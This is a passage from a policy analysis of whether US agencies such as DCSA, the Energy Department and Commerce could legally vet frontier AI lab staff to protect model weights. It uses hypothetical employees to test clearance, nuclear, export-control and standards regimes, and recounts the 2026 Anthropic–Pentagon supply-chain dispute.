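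Mitch and colleagues are less convincing about the full clearance, which they treat as an extension of existing processes to people whose work is of national interest. The 1995 order requires a need for classified information, which an employee can lack even when their work is of enormous national interest. A programme of full clearances without contracts would therefore also need a change, which a president could make by amending the order. An executive order could also give DCSA the mission of conducting tailored investigations, but it could not add the protection of a company's trade secrets to the purposes for which Congress lets agencies demand police records.

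### Would a contract solve the problem?

Where the law requires a contract, the Defense Department could award the lab one. It already buys a lot of AI. In July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

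The department could use an unclassified contract to require background checks, as NASA did with Caltech, for lab employees who adapt a model to military use, run the service or handle the department's data. Their work for the government would give the department a mission-related reason to vet them, and the contract would oblige the lab to act on the results. DCSA could also request police records, since Congress lists the fitness of contractor employees among the purposes for which it may do so.

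Ruth is a harder case because she trains the commercial model. The department could argue that its own version is derived from hers, so anyone who can tamper with her model can damage a military system. This is a good argument, and probably the best one for vetting her under existing law. It gives the department, as a customer, its own interest in her reliability without claiming that the government owns the weights. But because the argument is about sabotage, it better justifies asking whether Ruth would plant a flaw in the model than whether she would sell a copy to a foreign company.

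The lab would also have to accept a clause covering people who do no work on the contract. It might refuse, or sell the same model through another contractor and leave the negotiation to that company. Defense One reports that a recent overhaul of military purchasing encourages officials to buy from the commercial market. A demand to investigate most of a vendor's research staff fits poorly with that policy, although a determined buyer could still make it.

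A small classified contract would make the lab eligible for the industrial security programme. For example, if the department hired the lab to use classified reports to study how foreign intelligence services might steal its model weights, the contracting office could sponsor it for a facility clearance. DCSA may also allow a limited clearance for a single, narrowly defined contract if the office explains its compelling need and formally accepts the risk.

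Few people would be cleared under such a contract. They would include the managers who must hold clearances at any cleared company, the security team, and perhaps the engineers who run the systems that store the weights. System administrators often have access to more than any researcher does, so a lab might reasonably start with them. Ruth would not be cleared, because she does not need to read intelligence reports to train a model. DCSA would end a limited clearance when the need for access ended.

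Even for the cleared staff, this vetting would be poorly suited to protecting weights. The employee fills in the government's questionnaire, and the lab's security officer reviews it only to check that it is complete. Under section 117.10(d) of the eCFR text, the lab may not use the answers for anything else. If an administrator lists a brother who works for a foreign ministry, the lab cannot restrict the administrator's access to the weights because of it. DCSA tells the lab when it denies, suspends or revokes someone's eligibility, and the lab must then cut off that person's access to classified information. The rule does not require the lab to cut off access to the weights too. Most labs would probably do so anyway, even though the notice might concern an old tax debt.

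The programme also works badly as a hiring screen. A lab may request an investigation before someone's first day only if that person will need classified information immediately and has accepted a written job offer. The offer must commit the lab to starting the employment within 45 days of a favourable decision. The lab therefore could not have a shortlist of candidates vetted before choosing whom to hire.

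### The citizenship rule

If the lab won a classified contract that needed Ruth's skills, she could apply for a clearance because she is a US citizen. Tomas has a green card but could not apply, because he is a Czech citizen. The industrial security rule requires contractors to make every effort to keep non-citizens out of duties that may require classified access.

DCSA can make an exception called a limited access authorization. Tomas would need unique or unusual skills that a specific government contract urgently required, and the lab would have to show that no citizen who held a clearance, or could get one, was readily available. A senior official of the contracting agency would have to approve the request. DCSA can give citizens temporary access while it investigates them, but it could not do this for Tomas.

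The authorization would be a poor fit for this job, even though a leading AI researcher might well meet the test of unusual skills. It can never cover Top Secret information, nuclear weapons data, communications security material or intelligence, and it covers other information only if the government has cleared that information for release to the Czech Republic. Tomas would have slightly better access to NATO information than a colleague from India or China, because the Czech Republic is a member, but DCSA would need a certificate from the Czech authorities, and he could use the access only on a particular NATO contract. Because the authorization excludes intelligence, he could not join the hypothetical study of foreign spies, even if he knew more than anyone about how a thief would copy the weights.

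Congress has also required the Secretary, under section 1564b of title 10 of the U.S. Code, to develop standards and a central process for vetting foreign individuals who don't have a clearance but need access to the department's systems, facilities, personnel, information or operations. This suggests that the Pentagon can investigate non-citizens, but the process covers only access to something that belongs to the department. Tomas might fall under section 1564b if an unclassified contract required him to work on a military network, but not simply because he has access to the lab's own weights.

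The department's existing powers are therefore most useful for vetting citizens on government projects and least useful for vetting foreign researchers on commercial ones. A lab worried about foreign intelligence services would want nearly the reverse. Those services can recruit citizens too, but they usually have more ways to pressure someone whose parents still live under their government.

### Whether DCSA could cope

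If the labs together sent DCSA 10,000 employees, they would add less than 0.5 percent to its investigations for fiscal year 2025 and about 1.4 percent to its roughly 723,000 adjudications, so the number of people is not the main difficulty. The added work would be somewhat greater than these percentages, because many of these employees have lived abroad, where American investigators cannot easily interview neighbours in person.

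Company clearances are a tighter bottleneck. Figures from December 2025 in Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, an article for the same recruitment site, show that DCSA handled roughly 1,500 to 1,700 applications a year and returned 67 percent of them as incomplete. The agency doesn't publish a processing time, but Anthropic waited 18 months for its Top Secret facility clearance, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A lab starting the process from scratch could train and replace a generation of models in that time.

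DCSA's workload may grow. Mark Nehmer, an official at the agency, estimated in June 2026 that the purchasing overhaul would leave it with some 43,000 clearance requests a year, Defense One reports. He probably meant requests from companies, since DCSA already decides far more cases than that about individuals. Nehmer hopes to use AI to cut parts of the process from "months to hours", with a human analyst making the final decision. He did not name the AI systems, but if they came from a frontier lab, DCSA could end up using a company's model to help vet that company's employees.

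DCSA is also changing how it monitors people after clearing them. It used to reinvestigate them every few years. In May 2026 it replaced these reinvestigations for contractor staff with an updated questionnaire every five years, whatever their clearance level, according to *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Smith, 2026). In June it stopped accepting requests for the old reinvestigations. Between questionnaires, the agency relies on automated record checks. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that about 948,000 industry employees were enrolled in these checks in September, roughly a quarter of everyone enrolled.

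Automated checks can find an arrest within days instead of years. They are much less likely to detect that a foreign intelligence officer posing as a recruiter has befriended a lab's engineer at a conference, because nobody enters that in a database. A new round of interviews might also miss it, but the interviewer would have a chance to ask the engineer's friends.

Contractors have also complained about the new system. LaToya Coleman, who runs security at the defense contractor MANTECH, told a government advisory committee in September that unresolved alerts had kept some employees from moving to new positions. She asked DCSA to provide expected processing times and to give company security officers a role in resolving alerts. A DCSA official answered that the agency was collecting more information on how it handles alerts and had trouble reaching some of the people who had triggered them.

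The National Background Investigation Services, the computer system DCSA uses to manage investigations, decisions and continuous vetting, is behind schedule. Smith reports that early in 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned that the project still had no fully reliable schedule and could face further delays. DCSA has kept working through millions of cases despite the delay, so the delay does not prove that it would fail the labs, but it does make this a bad time to add a new kind of case with its own forms, criteria and disclosure rules.

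### A customer that vets its suppliers

The Defense Department buys the labs' models and negotiates the terms, so its interest in the labs goes beyond protecting their weights. If it also vetted their staff, it would hold personal files on a lab's engineers during any contract dispute with that lab. The department had a contract dispute with Anthropic in 2026.

Intelligence and defense agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and DCSA had granted the facility clearance while Anthropic's restrictions on military use were in force. In the autumn of 2025 the department asked the company to drop those restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that otherwise he would designate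 it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply its models without the restrictions. Anthropic refused.

The department then made two designations under separate statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. One rests on section 3252 of title 10 and the other on section 4713 of title 41, part of a 2018 law on the security of federal purchasing. Different courts heard the two cases and reached opposite results.

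In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27 on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. The government's only justification was a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. Government lawyers had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the only remaining argument was that the department could not trust the company. Lin also gave weight to the fact that officials had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security days before calling it a danger, and that they kept negotiating with it afterwards.

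The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1 on September 25. The majority held that the department had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its systems created a risk covered by the 2018 law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). In April, the court had called the case's questions "novel and difficult" in an order reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026).

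The department's supporters argue that a military cannot depend on a supplier that keeps a say over lawful operations. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but complains that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty such a supplier creates. The Justice Department has described the section 3252 designation as narrower than Hegseth's first announcement suggested. It told the California court that defense contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the department, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

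Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, though three is a small sample. The designation remains in effect unless the court changes it.

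This dispute concerns a company's products, and neither side's case depends on any employee's clearance. It would be unfair to treat it as evidence that DCSA's adjudicators follow the Secretary's wishes. They decide cases against written criteria, and a contractor's employee can contest the result at a hearing. If anything, DCSA's record here is reassuring, since it examined Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it while the disputed restrictions were in place.

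However, DCSA's favourable judgment did not protect the company when the Secretary disagreed. A facility clearance also depends on the department judging that the company does not pose an "unacceptable risk", which gives a hostile official considerable discretion. After the events of 2026, a lab might reasonably hesitate to give the same department a list of its most important engineers, with details of their debts, divorces and foreign relatives.

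A more practical problem is that vetting tied to a contract can end while the security risk remains. On March 6, because of a dispute over autonomous weapons, the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. If the vetting of Anthropic's staff had depended on supplying those products, it would have lost its legal basis and ended. The engineers would still have had access to the weights, and foreign intelligence services would have been just as interested in them.

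Another agency with its own mission and funding could sponsor the vetting and pay DCSA to investigate. A dispute over military contracts would then be less likely to end the programme, and the sponsor could decide what to tell the lab. The Secretary of Defense would still be in charge of the investigators.

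## The Energy Department

The Defense Department vets company staff mainly under executive orders, which a president can change. The Energy Department has a firmer basis, because Congress wrote personnel vetting into the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which governs nuclear weapons and nuclear power. To control nuclear technology, Congress required a background investigation of anyone who was to learn the technology's secrets, including people at private companies.

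The Act calls those secrets Restricted Data. eCFR's *Permits for Access to Restricted Data* defines the term as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, or the use of that material to produce energy. Special nuclear material is mainly plutonium and enriched uranium.

Ordinary information becomes classified when an official decides it should be. On the government's reading of the Act, data on these subjects is Restricted Data, and therefore secret, from the moment someone produces it, even if that person is a private scientist with no government contract. It stays secret until the department finds that publication would carry no "undue risk" (section 142 in the U.S. Code). In 1979 the government used this theory to get a court order against *The Progressive*, a magazine whose writer had worked out from public sources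 and interviews how a hydrogen bomb functions. The government dropped the case after others published similar material, so no appeals court fully tested the theory.

This matters for frontier labs because they own the weights they want to protect. Congress did not treat private ownership of nuclear technology as a bar to government control.

### Who investigates and who decides

Congress gave the Act's powers to the Atomic Energy Commission, which it abolished in 1974. The Energy Department eventually took over the weapons and research work, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the licensing of private nuclear companies. The Act still refers to "the Commission".

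Section 145 of the Act, as printed in the U.S. Code, requires contractors and licensees to agree in writing not to let anyone see Restricted Data until investigators have reported on the person's "character, associations, and loyalty" and the department has determined that access "will not endanger the common defense and security". A separate subsection, which does not require a contract, applies the same rule to the department's own staff and to anyone else it admits to the data.

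The statute assigns the investigation to the Director of the Office of Personnel Management, but in practice DCSA now conducts it. If DCSA finds signs of questionable loyalty, it must refer the case to the FBI for a full investigation. The FBI also investigates anyone employed in a Special Access Program, a secret programme with extra restrictions, and the president can assign it other groups. The Energy Department may accept another agency's investigation if that agency granted a clearance based on it.

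The Energy Department makes the decision itself, under part 710 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. eCFR's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* describes what happens when an investigation finds a problem. A local security director first tries to resolve the problem, usually by talking to the person. If that fails, a senior official at the site can ask headquarters to open a formal review. The person then receives a letter explaining the doubts in as much detail as national security permits, and has 20 days to ask for a hearing.

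An administrative judge, a lawyer employed by the department, hears the case. The person can bring a lawyer, call witnesses and, "if possible", cross-examine the government's witnesses. The judge may consider a statement from a confidential informant whom the person cannot question, but must take that disadvantage into account. Any remaining doubt counts against the person. They can appeal an unfavourable decision to a panel.

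These rules would put Energy in a better position than a sponsor that had to invent a procedure. The hearings in *Greene v. McElroy* lacked explicit approval, but Energy's rules have it, because the exceptions for informants follow President Eisenhower's 1960 order and a statute requires the clearance.

The Energy Department's rules apply to more people than the Pentagon's do. Part 710 covers people employed by the department, its contractors or companies that hold an access permit, as well as "other persons designated by the Secretary of Energy". An official who wanted to vet Ruth would naturally cite that last phrase.

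The Secretary could designate Ruth, but that would not help much. The procedures exist to decide whether someone may see classified matter, handle special nuclear material or hold a "sensitive position". Ruth is not seeking any of these, so the department would have nothing to grant or refuse. A sensitive position comes closest, because it need not involve classified information and a contractor's employee can hold one. But it must be a position "within or in support of a department or agency", and Ruth's job supports her lab's commercial business.

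### Access permits for private companies

The 1954 Act opened nuclear power to private industry, but most of what a company needed to know about reactors was still secret, so a manufacturer could hardly decide whether to enter the business. In the mid-1950s the Atomic Energy Commission therefore began to issue access permits, which let companies study Restricted Data for their own civilian purposes without a government contract. Congress acknowledged that people outside the usual categories might hold such access in 1956, when it added the words "any other person authorized access to Restricted Data" to a neighbouring section, according to the notes in the U.S. Code.

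The current version of the scheme, part 725, dates from 1976. A company applies in its own name and describes its business and how it would use the data. It must show a need for Secret information, but only a potential use for most Confidential information. It cannot get weapons designs, Top Secret information or non-nuclear military secrets. A permit normally lasts two years.

The permit approves the company's request, but each employee who will read the data must still go through the investigation and decision that section 145 requires. The company pays the department's charges for this. Individual applicants must be US citizens, and corporate applicants must be organised under US law. A company seeking data on separating uranium isotopes must also be free of foreign control, report its technical results every quarter and let officials inspect its experimental equipment. Access to the more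 detailed category costs most applicants $25,000.

It is harder to establish whether companies still use the scheme. The rule was in force on August 7, 2026, according to eCFR, but its text is plainly old, requiring forms in triplicate and listing nuclear-powered ramjets among the available subjects. A company planning to enrich uranium could still benefit from a permit. Reactor builders have less need for one because the government has declassified most civilian reactor technology.

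In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) proposed that part 725 expire after five years unless the Secretary extended it. Most other regulations on the list would get one year, but the department reasoned that those protecting its information, materials and staff deserved longer. The proposal does not cover part 710, and letting a regulation expire would not repeal section 145. Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) reports that the department withdrew a faster version on July 9 after objections, leaving the identical proposal pending.

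Access permits allow private employees to be cleared without a government contract. A company's own business plans create the need for access, and the company pays. But a lab cannot use the permits to protect its weights, because the applicant must want to read the government's secrets. A lab building a model to design reactors might honestly apply for reactor data and have that project's team cleared, but it could not explain why everyone who can copy its weights needs that data.

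### Vetting people who could steal material

Someone can steal plutonium without knowing how to build a bomb, so the NRC vets certain workers based on what they could take or damage, in addition to any clearance they need for secrets. The rule, *Criteria and Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access* (eCFR, title 10, part 11), applies to companies holding "formula quantities" of special nuclear material, roughly five kilograms of highly enriched uranium or two of plutonium.

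The company must first identify every job in which someone could steal the material, or commit sabotage that would expose the public to radiation, and describe those jobs in a security plan that the NRC approves. It has to consider whether a person could do either alone, with a less trusted accomplice, or by ordering or coercing somebody else. The list includes guards, managers who can change security procedures, people who work unescorted in alarm stations, and the drivers and pilots who move the material.

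Anyone in such a job needs a "U" authorization, which requires the same level of investigation as a Top Secret clearance. People who only need to walk unescorted through the outer protected area need an "R" authorization, which requires the same level of investigation as a Secret clearance. The company files the application, DCSA investigates, and the NRC decides. With a few exceptions, nobody may start the job before the decision. A U authorization needs renewal every five years and an R every ten.

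The company also pays the fee, which is DCSA's price plus 90.2 percent for the NRC's own work. If DCSA charged $5,000 for an investigation, the company would pay $9,510. The NRC has authority to keep these fees, so it avoids a problem most agencies would face if they tried to fund a vetting service with the labs' money. When an applicant already has a suitable clearance from another agency, the fee is only $95.

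Several writers on AI security have noticed the resemblance. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for defending AI systems against the most capable states, says that better screening of AI staff may require changes to the law and cites the NRC as a precedent for such changes. However, it would assign the screening to Homeland Security's cyber agency and DCSA, not to the Energy Department.

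### Would model weights fit?

A lab could adopt much of part 11. It could list the jobs in which a person acting alone can copy the weights, disable the alarms that would reveal the copying, or order a junior colleague to do it. The list would include Ruth, Tomas, the storage system administrators and some of the security team. Researchers who can query a model but not download it would fall into a lower group or need no vetting. Part 11 itself contains no citizenship requirement, so a scheme modeled on it could in principle include Tomas.

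The analogy with nuclear material has limits. If a worker steals plutonium, the next inventory should show the loss. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, and the lab can never be sure of recovering every copy. That strengthens the case for vetting people before they get access. But a lab can also let hundreds of people use a model without letting them copy it, which is cheaper than investigating them all. Five kilograms of highly enriched uranium is also a stable threshold, and nobody has an equivalent for models. Weights that are valuable this year may be less capable than a freely downloadable model in two years.

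The larger difficulty is that model weights are not nuclear material. Under the Act, officials can add substances to the definition of special nuclear material, but only with the president's written agreement and only if the substances can release substantial amounts of atomic energy, which weights cannot do.

Restricted Data is a slightly more promising category. A model trained on a large part of the internet may have learned a good deal about nuclear weapons, and a lawyer could try to argue that its weights contain "data concerning" weapon design. The argument would be strong for a model fine-tuned on actual Restricted Data, and the people handling that model would need clearances.

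The same argument would have absurd results if applied to ordinary commercial models. Everyone with access to the weights would immediately need a clearance, Tomas would have to leave his job, and anyone who had downloaded a comparable open model would be holding nuclear secrets. A lab could also escape the protection by filtering nuclear physics out of the training data, even though the model would be just as valuable to a foreign state for writing software or breaking into computers.

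The Energy Department cannot extend the material-based rule to model weights on its own, because that would take a new statute. In section 146 of the Act, Congress said the Commission had "no power to control or restrict the dissemination of information" except where a law granted it.

### The lab staff Energy could sponsor now

The Energy Department has a legitimate reason to vet a few people at frontier labs. Its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the nuclear arsenal, helps labs find out whether their models would help someone build a nuclear weapon. Anthropic began this work with the NNSA in 2024. To judge whether a model's answer is dangerously accurate, someone must compare it with real weapon designs, which are Restricted Data. A lab employee who takes part in that comparison needs a clearance, which the department can sponsor.

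Vetting this employee meets all the legal requirements. Section 145 makes the vetting part of the department's mission, and DCSA can demand police records because the purpose is access to classified information. The department can pay for the clearance as part of its own weapons-security work. If the employee is denied clearance, the lab must keep them away from the data.

But a lab needs only a few such people. NNSA's own experts can question the model and tell the lab which kinds of answers to block, without explaining why those answers are accurate. A handful of cleared employees at each lab could receive the classified results and supervise the fixes. Clearing the rest of the research staff would increase the number of people who know nuclear secrets without improving the evaluation.

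The Genesis Mission, an effort led by Energy to build a national AI platform for science, may eventually involve more people. President Trump started it with an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (Department of Energy, 2026) counts 297 projects in the mission's first year. Los Alamos and Sandia, two of the laboratories that design nuclear weapons, lead 13 projects in fields such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, according to Horwath's *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* (2026).

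The president's Genesis Mission order gives Energy its own vetting duty. According to Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, the department must enforce "rigorous vetting and authorization procedures" for collaborators who use the Mission's resources. This duty is stronger than the instruction in NSPM-11, which makes help with personnel vetting optional. It also does not depend on classified information, so Energy could use it to run something like a tailored investigation of a private employee.

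The duty applies only to the Mission's resources, such as its data and computers. In December 2025, 24 organisations signed memorandums of understanding with the department, FedScoop reports. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* names Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI among them. Signing a memorandum does not give a company's staff access to the Mission's computers. OpenAI describes its memorandum as a framework for sharing information, with specific projects left to later agreements. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that technology companies pledged that sum to the Mission's consortium in October 2026. A physicist at Los Alamos can use those credits without any of the donor's employees having access to the laboratory's data.

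Suppose Ruth's lab sends her to Los Alamos for three months to adapt its model to a fusion project. Energy could vet her as an outside collaborator, or sponsor her for a clearance if the project involved Restricted Data. If it found something alarming, it could bar her from Los Alamos's computers, but she would return to her usual job, where she could still copy the model's weights. If Energy suspended a clearance she already held, part 710 would require it to notify her employer at once. That would at least prompt the lab to ask questions, although Energy would explain its reasons to Ruth rather than to the lab.

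Tomas could not join the classified version of the project. Section 145 has no citizenship test, but part 710 also carries out the 1995 order, which ordinarily limits clearances to citizens. He could more easily join an unclassified fusion project, since the national laboratories have long reviewed foreign scientists before giving them access to unclassified facilities. Energy may be better placed than the Pentagon to vet someone like him, provided he has a reason to be at a national laboratory. Energy has no power to sponsor him or Ruth while they stay at the AI lab and train its commercial model.

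The numbers could grow. In section 4(d) of NSPM-11, the White House tells the Secretary of Energy to develop AI for national security missions through Genesis, including with private partners. Nevo makes a more ambitious proposal: Energy or the Defense Department would lead the construction of highly secure, government-owned data centers and admit only vetted people needed to run them. If a lab moved its weights into such a building, Energy would control the site much as NASA controlled the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and could require checks on those who entered. Nevo estimates that the full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars, and they would not exist for years.

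### A stricter standard

The Energy Department requires more than a clearance for its most dangerous jobs. Its Human Reliability Program (10 CFR part 712) applies to people who work with nuclear explosives or large quantities of special nuclear material, and to people who know the weaknesses in the systems that protect these explosives and materials in transit. They must already hold a Q clearance, which the department's *What Is the HRP?* describes as approval for access to classified matter up to Top Secret, including Restricted Data, where the work requires it.

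A background investigation mostly looks at a person's past, while the Human Reliability Program is meant to detect trouble as it develops. According to eCFR's *Human Reliability Program*, each participant has four annual reviews, by a supervisor, medical staff, management and the department's security officials. The medical staff can order psychological tests. Participants take unannounced drug and alcohol tests at least once every 12 months, and those in certain positions may face a polygraph. All participants must report any physical or mental condition that needs treatment, as well as worrying behaviour by colleagues. Someone who has used a hallucinogen in the past five years cannot take part.

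This would catch some things the ordinary checks miss. A supervisor might notice that an engineer has become secretive, angry or desperate for money long before an arrest or a bankruptcy appears in a database. It would also be a drastic change for a software company. Doubts count against the employee here too. Employees might hide depression from their doctors to keep their jobs, and the rule on hallucinogens would probably exclude some excellent researchers.

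The programme covers only employees of the department, its contractors and their subcontractors. Its regulations define contractors broadly enough to include companies working under a licence or "other arrangement" with the government. They also allow officials to add any position with "the potential to significantly impact national security". In theory, Energy might enrol a lab employee who ran a critical system for Genesis. It could not enrol Ruth for her commercial work, and the Q clearance requirement rules out Tomas altogether.

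One part of the programme would be useful to labs even without the medical tests. Before officials add a new position to the programme, they must consider whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make that unnecessary, and adopt those controls if practicable. A lab that asked the same question about everyone who can copy its weights might find that most of them do not need that access. Requiring two people to approve any export of the weights would protect better against a dishonest engineer than an annual interview with a psychologist would.

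### Judging a partner's staff

The Energy Department would bring relevant expertise. For decades it has supervised private contractors who handle nuclear secrets, and its laboratories run some of the world's largest computers. LawAI, a research organisation on AI and the law, considers the department well placed to contribute to AI-driven science because of its laboratories, computing and experience with large scientific infrastructure. Officials who understand how a computing cluster works are more likely to know that a junior storage administrator can be a greater security risk than a famous scientist.

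The department is also a developer and an enthusiastic user of AI. NNSA (2026) announced in June that it had used AI and 3D printing to take an experimental flight test vehicle from design to testing at unusual speed. Energy relies on frontier AI labs for models and, since October, for a share of $2.4 billion in donated tools and credits. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, reports that the Mission's director, Darío Gil, pushed back in November on reports that his office was diverting research funds to it. Because the department relies on the labs and faces questions about how it funds Genesis, it has reason to keep its donors happy.

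The danger would therefore be the opposite of the Pentagon's. Energy's officials might be too lenient about an engineer an important project depended on, or process a partner's cases ahead of those from a lab outside the Mission. Nobody has shown that this has happened with any lab employee's clearance, but the incentive is strong enough that a sponsor should plan for it.

Part 710 already forbids officials to use its procedures to retaliate against people for exercising their legal rights. It also bars administrative judges from considering how losing a person's access would affect the department's programme. That is a good safeguard, but most cases never reach a judge. If the local official is satisfied with an engineer's explanation, the engineer gets the clearance without a hearing.

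At Office of Science sites, the office's deputy director for operations designates both the local security official and the manager who reviews the case. Gil directs Genesis and is also the under secretary for science. If Energy ever vetted lab staff in large numbers, it would be wiser to send their cases to the headquarters security office than to managers whose projects need those staff.

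## The Commerce Department, its AI standards center and its export-control bureau

The Commerce Department deals with frontier labs in two ways. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models that the labs choose to share, but it has no power over their employees. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces export controls that the labs have to obey, and it has power over some of their foreign employees but none of their American ones.

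### CAISI tests models, not people

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The Biden administration founded CAISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that it recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Most published material still uses the 2025 name.

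Commerce runs the center under NIST's general powers to do research, work with companies and develop voluntary standards. Since January 2021 those powers have expressly covered best practices for trustworthy AI, including its security. Congress did not create the center, and in May 2026 it still had no permanent legal standing, as SecureWorld pointed out. That makes the center easier for a Secretary to reorganise or close. The House Science Committee advanced a bill in June that would write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

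NIST's powers let CAISI scientists examine whether a lab's model can help someone break into a power company's network, but not whether a lab employee has debts. Commerce is also not among the agencies Congress named when it gave federal investigators access to police records.

The center tests the labs' models under voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards weakened or removed so that evaluators could look for dangerous abilities.

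The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. A few people at each lab might need clearances to see the results, as with the Energy Department's nuclear tests, but that would give Commerce no reason to vet Ruth or Tomas.

CAISI could not afford a large vetting programme even if Congress authorised one. ABC News puts its budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, while *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) puts it at $15 million. At $5,000 each, 2,000 investigations would use up the whole $10 million. The think tank IFP wants Congress to provide at least $84 million a year and Sexton wants at least $100 million, but both want the money for work on AI models and their risks.

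The center has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, lasted four days before the administration pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, leaving NIST's director, Arvind Raman, as acting head. ABC News reports that in November the center still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials also described a recent request that the center's officials report informally to a White House office.

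### A vetting standard

CAISI could use its existing powers to start writing a vetting standard for labs. The standard could identify the jobs that need checks, set out what the checks should cover and how often to repeat them, and give employees a way to respond to an unfavourable finding. It could cover Ruth and Tomas equally, because a voluntary standard does not depend on citizenship or a classified contract.

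NIST has long published security documents that cover personnel screening. Special Publication 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, calls for organisations to screen people before giving them access to a system. Special Publication 800-171 applies the same requirement to companies that hold certain sensitive government information, and the Defense Department writes 800-171 into its contracts. NIST does not investigate anyone under either document.

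Others have suggested similar work for CAISI. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argues that CAISI is well placed to help companies, officials and outside experts agree on best practices, and has already had some success on a low budget. IFP recommends that CAISI, the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and federally funded research centers agree on guidelines for protecting model weights and test them in a government facility. Personnel vetting would fit well in those guidelines.

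A standard would settle what a lab wanted to know about each employee before any agency began looking for the answers. But it would not provide the check against intelligence files that labs most need from the government, and a lab with lax security could ignore the standard unless a customer or an insurer insisted on it.

### How export law reaches foreign employees

BIS controls exports of technology that has both civilian and military uses. A company may need a licence to send such technology abroad. Under the deemed-export rule, it may also need one to release controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, because the regulations treat the release as an export to that person's own country. Showing a colleague a file or explaining a design at a whiteboard can count as a release.

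Suppose Ruth and Tomas have a colleague, Wei, who is a Chinese citizen on a temporary work visa. The lab wants him to join a project that uses technology BIS controls for export to China. To do this, the lab must apply for a licence that covers only Wei. The application must include his résumé, which officials use to assess the risk that he would pass the technology on. The lab has to keep him off the controlled work while it waits for a decision. BIS can refuse the licence or attach safeguards to its approval.

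*Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, by Khawam and Schnabel in Just Security, describes this process and notes that citizens of some partner countries can receive certain controlled technology without a licence. No comparable exception covers Chinese citizens, although China is the largest source of elite AI researchers trained abroad.

A deemed-export licence is probably the closest thing in current law to government vetting of a lab employee who does no government work. BIS has a clear mission, the lab applies for a named person, and a refusal binds the lab. But the official who decides Wei's application is judging whether the technology may go to China through him, which is a narrower question than whether he is trustworthy. Answering it does not require the interviews and continuous vetting that come with a clearance.

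Ruth never needs such a licence, because she is a US citizen. Tomas is a Czech citizen, but he does not need one either, because he has a green card and the export regulations do not count lawful permanent residents as foreign persons. If either of them sent controlled technology to a foreign government, BIS's agents could investigate, because Congress has given them law enforcement powers. Those powers let BIS pursue suspected violations, but not check everyone in advance.

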